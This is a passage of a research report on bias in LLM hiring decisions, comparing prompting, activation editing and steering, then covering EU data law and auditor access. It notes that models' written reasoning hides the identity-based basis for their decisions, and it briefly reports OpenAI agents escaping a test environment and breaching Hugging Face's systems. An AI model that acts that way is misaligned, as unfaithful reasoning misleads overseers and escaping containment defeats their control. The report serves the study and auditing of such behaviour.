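Karvonen and Marks took up to 120 real résumés from information technology workers and made four versions of each, with names and pronouns suggesting a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. They asked models whether to interview each candidate and measured the gap in interview rates.

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups. The other two asked the model to check for hidden assumptions and set out fairness principles at length.

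With little other context, the instructions seemed to work, and the average racial gap was two percentage points or less in every model. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The average gap rose to 6.6 points in GPT-4o, 8.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.9 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.6 in Mistral Small, always in favour of Black candidates. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference, and descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced similar gaps.

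It was hard to predict when the instructions would fail. Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering reduced the racial gaps, although GPT-4o's gap still averaged 3.9 points. When the prompt also asked them to accept only about the top 10% of applicants, the average gaps ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 points.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision depended on the candidate's identity, and again found none. In one case, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", saying that her skills from military and government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and gave his lack of experience at a modern technology company as one reason. *Mechanics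 of Bias and Reasoning*, a 2026 study of more than 27,000 reasoning texts, similarly found that biased answers often came without biased statements in the reasoning.

### What editing added to the prompts

Karvonen and Marks could edit only open-weight models, so they tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with prompts alone. For the open-weight models, they took the race and gender directions from a separate synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios, such as hiring and credit applications. They kept the anti-bias instructions in the prompts when they edited activations, so they compared prompting alone with prompting plus editing.

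The table shows racial gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers indicate a bias in favour of Black candidates. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple prompts | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, edited | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
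| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Across all the tests, editing reduced the average gap to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than one. These averages understate the gaps for individual prompts, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, up from 3.6 before editing. The 5.4-point gap amounts to only 12 decisions out of 222, so it could be partly chance. If we ignore the direction of each gap, the average racial gap for a single prompt with Meta's details still fell from 7.0 points to 1.1.

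The edit also worked on a cue that was not in the data used to find the directions. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while most students at Georgetown and Emory are not Black. Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B both favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points on average. After editing, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 and 2.2 points. Removing names does not prevent this bias, because résumés legitimately include colleges.

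However, editing also changed the overall interview rates. In Mistral Small, it lowered the rate for Black candidates from 45.5% to 32.7% and left the rate for White candidates at about 33%. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to about 67%, from 58.6% for Black candidates and 48.3% for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes like these mainly to correcting bias, but that would not explain why both groups did better in Gemma-3 12B. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient. When the prompt described a job at General Motors and asked for roughly the top 10% of applicants, the model accepted 59% before editing and 74% after it.

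The anti-bias instructions probably received less tuning than the edit. The researchers changed the edit after projection failed on Gemma-3, but they did not optimise the instructions or add worked examples. They also did not compare editing with fine-tuning or with edits along random directions. Comparing the edit with flip fine-tuning on the same synthetic scenarios would be especially useful, because it would show whether the benefit comes from editing activations or just from having examples labelled by race and gender.

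### The same bias in newer models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the same set of résumés. It found gaps of about three to five points in favour of Black and female candidates where the models' reasoning mostly did not cite race or gender. In many other tests, the models did mention race or gender, though sometimes only to say it was not a factor. Hidden bias is therefore common, but models mention race or gender in their reasoning more often than Karvonen and Marks's results suggest.

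Gaps also seem smaller when the prompt contains less information about the company. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real job postings and pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model either favoured Black candidates, by at most 3.0 points, or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. The prompts named the company but did not describe its culture, so these results don't show how the newer models would behave in Karvonen and Marks's harder tests.

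The direction of the bias also depends on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from matched résumés. The estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and assigned role. Part of the difference came from adjectives and phrases the researchers had added, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. An employer who edits a model to equalise interview rates should therefore check its salary estimates separately.

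These three studies support the finding that models have hidden biases in hiring, but none of them edited a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks's evidence that editing activations reduces these biases comes from four open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025.

### Why a race subspace failed on a new template

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a different kind of edit. They asked Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B to make university admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions for the same profile across the four races, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It ranges from 0, when race never changes a decision, to 50.

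Prompting failed badly. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that race must not influence the decision made it reject everyone. In the admissions task, most of the instructions made LLaMA accept everyone.

The researchers then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry the applicant's race. They took pairs of applicants, a source and a target, and replaced part of the target's activation:

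H′ = P⊥H(target) + PH(source)

P keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. P was trained so that, after the swap, the model would make the decision it would have made if the target had the source's name. In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and swapping it produced the expected decision in up to 85% of cases.

To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's activation within the subspace with the average over all races. This reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In LLaMA, it reduced the score by 32% in admissions but did not work in hiring. Projecting the subspace out worked better for Gemma in admissions but made it reject everyone in hiring.

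The subspace then transferred poorly to other prompts:

- **From admissions to hiring:** The bias score fell from 7.3 to 2.7 with little change in the acceptance rate. However, removing 500 random dimensions also reduced it, to 4.0.
- **From ordinary sentences to a bulleted list:** The score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because the acceptance rate collapsed from 41% to 4%.
- **From names to explicitly stated race:** The score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing the layer's entire activation with an average worked almost as well.

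Several differences might explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's. Karvonen and Marks averaged activations over many scenarios and removed only one direction per attribute, while Nguyen and Tan trained a subspace on decisions from one template. That subspace covered a quarter of the dimensions, so it could easily have captured features of the template as well as race. Nguyen and Tan also edited only the prompt's last token in one layer, just before the model answers, so their edit could easily have disturbed the decision itself. Karvonen and Marks applied their race and gender edits to every token in every layer, and their models were four to 14 times larger. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most.

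The two studies also measure bias differently. Nguyen and Tan's score counts discriminatory instances, which may not show up in a gap in interview rates. In their hiring task, the score fell by 38%, while the gap between White and Black acceptance rates fell by 80%, from 7.5 percentage points to 1.5. Karvonen and Marks don't report how many individual decisions still depended on race after editing.

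The comparison with prompting was also uneven here. Nguyen and Tan searched over layers, tokens and subspace sizes for the edit, but tried only six fixed instructions. Models this small may also follow instructions poorly, so the failure of prompting here is weak evidence about larger models.

### Steering against dialect bias

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing steering against fine-tuning, prompting and a change to decoding in six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The bias is a tendency to continue African American English text in Standard American English. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

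The researchers computed a steering vector from 7,000 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. They used causal tracing, described earlier, to choose four layers and set the steering strength for each.

The fine-tuning method was LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Context-aware decoding gives the earlier text more influence over which words come next. One prompt contained only an instruction, and another contained four worked examples. The table shows averages over the six models.

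| Method | Matches African American English | Matches Standard American English | Gives both dialects the same sentiment label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 84.1% | 69% |
| Instruction only | 41.9% | 84.0% | 71% |
| Context-aware decoding | 43.4% | 83.9% | 71% |
| Four examples | 45.3% | 85.0% | 73% |
| LoRA | 47.6% | 83.4% | 72% |
| Steering | 59.7% | 83.2% | 77% |

Steering had the best result on every measure of bias in all six models, but it did not remove the bias. Three members of the research team, all native speakers of African American English, also compared continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%.

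Steering reduced fluency only slightly in most models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On Standard American English, steering raised perplexity by less than 5% in five models and by 19% in Phi-3. LoRA and context-aware decoding also raised it in Phi-3, by 12% and 14%. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points, within the margin of error. Stronger steering did more harm. At the highest setting, Phi-4 matched Standard American English only 68% of the time on validation data, down from 89%.

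The choice of layers mattered, but less than the tracing might suggest. Steering four random layers with the same dialect directions reduced the models' preference for Standard American English, measured by log-probability, about half as much as steering the layers chosen by tracing, and roughly as much as LoRA.

The prompting baseline was weak because the researchers instructed models to treat the dialects as equivalent and judge only the meaning, but not to match the writer's dialect. An instruction to continue in the same dialect would have been a more natural test. The researchers chose the steering strength for each model on validation data, but they don't report the LoRA settings or whether they tuned them. Steering beat LoRA by an average of 12 points at matching African American English. That lead is large enough that it might survive better LoRA tuning, but the study doesn't establish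 this.

### When prompts contain examples

Steering seems to help less when the prompt contains some of the same information as the steering vector. Cui and Chen built vectors from questions that three small models had answered correctly or incorrectly. Their best version improved accuracy on ten bias tasks by 10.1% on average. They compared it with prompts containing ten worked examples, taken from questions each model had got wrong. Steering alone was not consistently better than the examples alone, but adding it to the examples improved accuracy on the bias tasks by a further 3.2%.

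Some of editing's advantage over prompting in the hiring studies may come from its training data. The edits used many examples labelled by race, while the prompts contained only instructions. Nguyen and Tan also note that prompting beat activation steering on an earlier benchmark that did not focus on bias.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *FairSteer* that steering is preferable because prompts are sensitive to small changes in wording, and fine-tuning is expensive and can make models forget other abilities. But steering also needs careful set-up. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) tried 50 datasets for each type of bias to find good steering vectors, and combining several vectors worked better than using one. A fair comparison with prompting would allow a similar search for good prompts.

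### Side effects on other kinds of bias

Sparse autoencoders make steering more selective because researchers can turn each feature up or down separately. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Changing a feature sometimes had effects unrelated to its apparent meaning. Steering one feature related to neutrality reduced nine kinds of bias without lowering the quality of the text, so a general feature may be a better target than one tied to a single group.

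Later evidence on these features is mixed. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses them to reduce bias in models that process images and text, but acknowledges that reducing one bias can amplify another. It also cites work in which changing several features at once had side effects at least as bad as those of existing methods. In an earlier success, researchers removed gender features from a classifier that predicts professions, but *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too simple to show that the method would be useful in practice.

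Side effects are also hard to predict from the steering vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, so a vector for race could affect decisions about age even if the two vectors look unrelated. A better forecasting method correctly predicted whether the other behaviour would strengthen or weaken for 68% to 78% of major side effects.

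Fine-tuning can have the same problem, which *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) calls bias spillover. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) notes that many fine-tuning, steering and neuron-based methods target only one kind of bias. Karvonen and Marks edited activations for race and gender together but did not test other attributes, such as age or disability. An employer would need to test the other attributes separately before using the edited model.

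## Access to weights, demographic labels and the need for outside tests

A company that rents a closed model usually can't edit its activations. For the same reason, Karvonen and Marks could only prompt GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. A German retailer, for example, might screen job applicants with software from a recruitment company that sends each résumé to a rented closed model, whose activations the recruitment company probably can't edit.

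| Party | Has access to | Could do about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, activations, training data | Retrain the model, change neurons, edit activations |
| Recruitment company | Prompts and outputs | Rewrite prompts, add worked examples, remove names, adjust scores |
| Retailer | Recommendations and hiring records | Change the cutoff, have staff review decisions, switch supplier |
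| Outside auditor | Whatever the others allow | Submit matched résumés and compare the results |

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, so the recruitment company might be able to use flip fine-tuning without seeing the weights. If the company ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could edit activations as well as change prompts and scores.

Only the developer can edit the model, but it doesn't know whom the retailer interviewed or which ethnic groups the applicants belong to. The retailer may know this from a diversity survey. EU law limits how far the two can combine the retailer's data with the developer's access to the model.

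### When each method needs demographic labels

| Method | During training or tuning | To locate a neuron or direction | At each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, fairness penalties, adversarial training | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Flip fine-tuning | Yes, or synthetic pairs | Not applicable | No |
| Neuron repair, activation editing | No | Yes, or synthetic pairs | No |
| Group cutoffs, reject-option classification | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
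| Anti-bias prompt | No | Not applicable | No |

The last column matters most under anti-discrimination law. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group without good justification. Direct discrimination corresponds roughly to discriminatory instances, and indirect discrimination to the statistical parity difference. If the retailer used group cutoffs, such as 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men, it would treat individuals differently because of their sex, which EU law allows only in narrow circumstances. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests, and a model's score could well count as such a test.

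An activation edit carries less of this risk because it applies the same operation to every applicant. This is an advantage over group cutoffs but not over generic methods in general, since reweighing and flip fine-tuning also need no demographic label when making a decision. Any of these methods could still leave a gap between groups large enough to count as indirect discrimination.

### EU rules on using sensitive data against bias

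The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a company can usually use them under the ordinary rules. The AI Act originally gave a legal basis for using the special categories only to providers of high-risk systems, such as the recruitment company in this example. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer, such as the retailer, uses it.

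The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 replaced this rule with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators call bias correction a "substantial public interest" and point out that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary and meets six conditions:

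1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
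6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition directly affects white-box repair, because a company that could find a race direction using synthetic scenarios, as Karvonen and Marks did, would struggle to justify using real people's ethnicity to locate the bias. It might still need real labels to measure the gap among actual applicants. The fourth condition appears to stop the retailer from sending ethnicity records to the model developer or an outside auditor, but the retailer could run the auditor's calculations itself and share only the totals. It is less clear whether a contractor working on the retailer's behalf would count as another party. The fifth condition may leave the retailer without labels when the developer next updates the model.

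These conditions were contested. The European Commission had proposed a threshold of "necessary", which the Council and Parliament raised to "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The legal news site Mondaq reports that EU data-protection authorities had raised concerns about extending the use of sensitive data. The digital rights group EDRi still objects to the final version, arguing in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards.

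Article 4a already applies, but the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring software and other stand-alone systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. From December 2027, the recruitment company will have to check its data for bias. Article 4a allows the retailer to look for bias but doesn't require it to. Software already on the market before December 2027 generally falls under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. If repairing bias counted as a significant change, a company might have a reason not to do it.

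A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes Article 4a, which covers the deliberate use of sensitive data to counter bias, from a proposed exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets. That exception is not yet law. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider data proposal on 21 October 2026.

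### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside auditors need more than query access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test can change the model's behaviour on those cases alone. The auditor also can't tell from queries whether a fair answer comes from the model or from a filter on its outputs. With the weights, an auditor could test the model without the filter, search for failures using gradients, and fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns. Training data and documentation could help the auditor trace the problem to its source.

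*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more cautious position, arguing that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it shows how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need more access.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions for classifiers with five inputs. More access to the classifier's layers reduced the average error by only one to three percentage points. Increasing the number of queries from four to 100 reduced it by four to ten points, provided the auditor's network was large enough. This makes sense because the gap depends on the classifier's outputs, which queries reveal directly. An auditor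 who could send thousands of queries would probably gain even less from access to the layers, at least for this measure. Gradients can help with a different task, finding rare discriminatory instances.

Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In the second task, the developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different person. An auditor who saw only decisions did no better than chance at spotting this, with an AUC of 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the AUC rose by 0.08 when Goyal and colleagues also gave the auditor the raw score, and by about another 0.11 when they added all the hidden layers. Detection was still far from reliable. A dishonest developer might also fake the activations, although this is harder than faking a decision. The classifiers were tiny, so these results are weak evidence of how well the approach would work on a language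 model.

Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or leak weights that others could misuse. Casper and colleagues propose several compromises:

- **Remote access:** Auditors run white-box tests through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could also develop tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. The API must restrict some requests, because certain combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the model.
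- **Supervised access on site:** Auditors work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- **Legal duties:** Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest bind auditors, as they do in finance.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) has the narrower aim of letting auditors verify that an agency used the model and settings it declared, while keeping both secret from applicants. A similar check could confirm that the retailer's software runs the repaired model and not an earlier version.

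Supervised access can still be too limited to answer the important questions. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the researchers' report.

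### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outside access to models depended on developers' discretion and that access to model internals was highly limited. The EU's AI Office, however, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the office can demand weights, source code and the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of its tests, which makes it harder to tune a model to them.

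On 27 November, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access over a long period. The Commission's *Call for participants* does not specify what evaluators should see, what they may publish or when a developer may redact it. The workshop concerns systemic risks from general-purpose models, so it may be of little help to an auditor of hiring software.

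For some high-risk systems, an independent "notified body" must check compliance. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives these bodies full access to training and test data where they need it, but access to a model's parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. Hiring software is not on the amended Act's list of systems for which authorities designate these bodies, so the recruitment company would normally assess its own compliance. From December 2027, the company and its supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access the company needs to comply. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, this provision contains no general right to the weights.

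### Why the repair must be judged by its results

The developer could erase a race direction and show an auditor that no linear classifier can now detect race in that layer. The retailer's interview rates still might not change, because the model may never have used that direction or may recover race from other information. Casper and colleagues suggest that failing to detect a user's politics in a model's activations would be strong evidence that the model won't flatter the user's political views. That inference holds only if the detector would catch the information in any usable form, and small neural networks often recover information that linear classifiers miss.

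Internal detectors can also fail in new settings. In a third task, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on language models' activations to recognise one type of lie. With the most data and access, the average AUC was 0.99 on that type but 0.67 on others. On one of the new types, detectors with access to the hidden layers did worse than those using only the probabilities of the words in the reply. A racial bias detector built from names might fail in the same way on dialect or college membership.

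Later training can undo a bias repair. If the developer changes a neuron's weights to reduce bias but then trains the model on the same biased hiring decisions, gradient descent tends to restore the old weights because they lower the loss. An activation edit can fail because it uses a direction calculated for one version of the model, and that direction may represent something else in the next version. Prama and colleagues found that fine-tuning could change nearly all the top-ranked edges for bias. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training, though this is indirect evidence about bias repairs.

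### How to test a repaired model

For the retailer's software, a sound test would start after the developer has fixed the details of the repair, and the auditor would keep the test résumés secret. It would include the following:

- **New contexts:** The auditor uses job adverts, company descriptions and résumé formats that the developer did not use for the repair. If the developer found the race direction from names, the test also signals race through colleges, affiliations and dialect.
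- **Groups the repair did not use:** After a repair based on Black and White applicants, the auditor tests Asian and Latino applicants, and also age, disability and religion.
- **Intersections:** Suppose the software interviews 20% of Black women, 40% of Black men, 40% of White women and 20% of White men. If the four groups are equally large, the rates by race and by sex are all 30%, so checking each attribute separately would find no gap.
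- **Unrelated abilities:** General knowledge scores are not enough. The auditor checks whether the software still recognises qualified applicants, and whether experience and skills affect the score as much as before.
- **A tuned black-box baseline:** The prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning get the same labelled data and as many attempts at improvement as the internal repair. The auditor compares the methods at similar interview rates and similar accuracy in choosing qualified applicants.

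A comparison with random edits of the same size would also show whether localisation contributed anything.

The test needs enough cases to find small gaps. If about 30% of applicants get an interview, measuring the gap between two groups to within two percentage points takes roughly 4,000 people in each group. With matched résumés, about 480 pairs give the same precision if changing the name reverses 5% of decisions. Matched résumés also avoid using real applicants' sensitive data. However, they can't measure gaps that come from differences in applicants' experience or qualifications, so the retailer still needs some labelled records. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model or the recruitment company changes its prompt.
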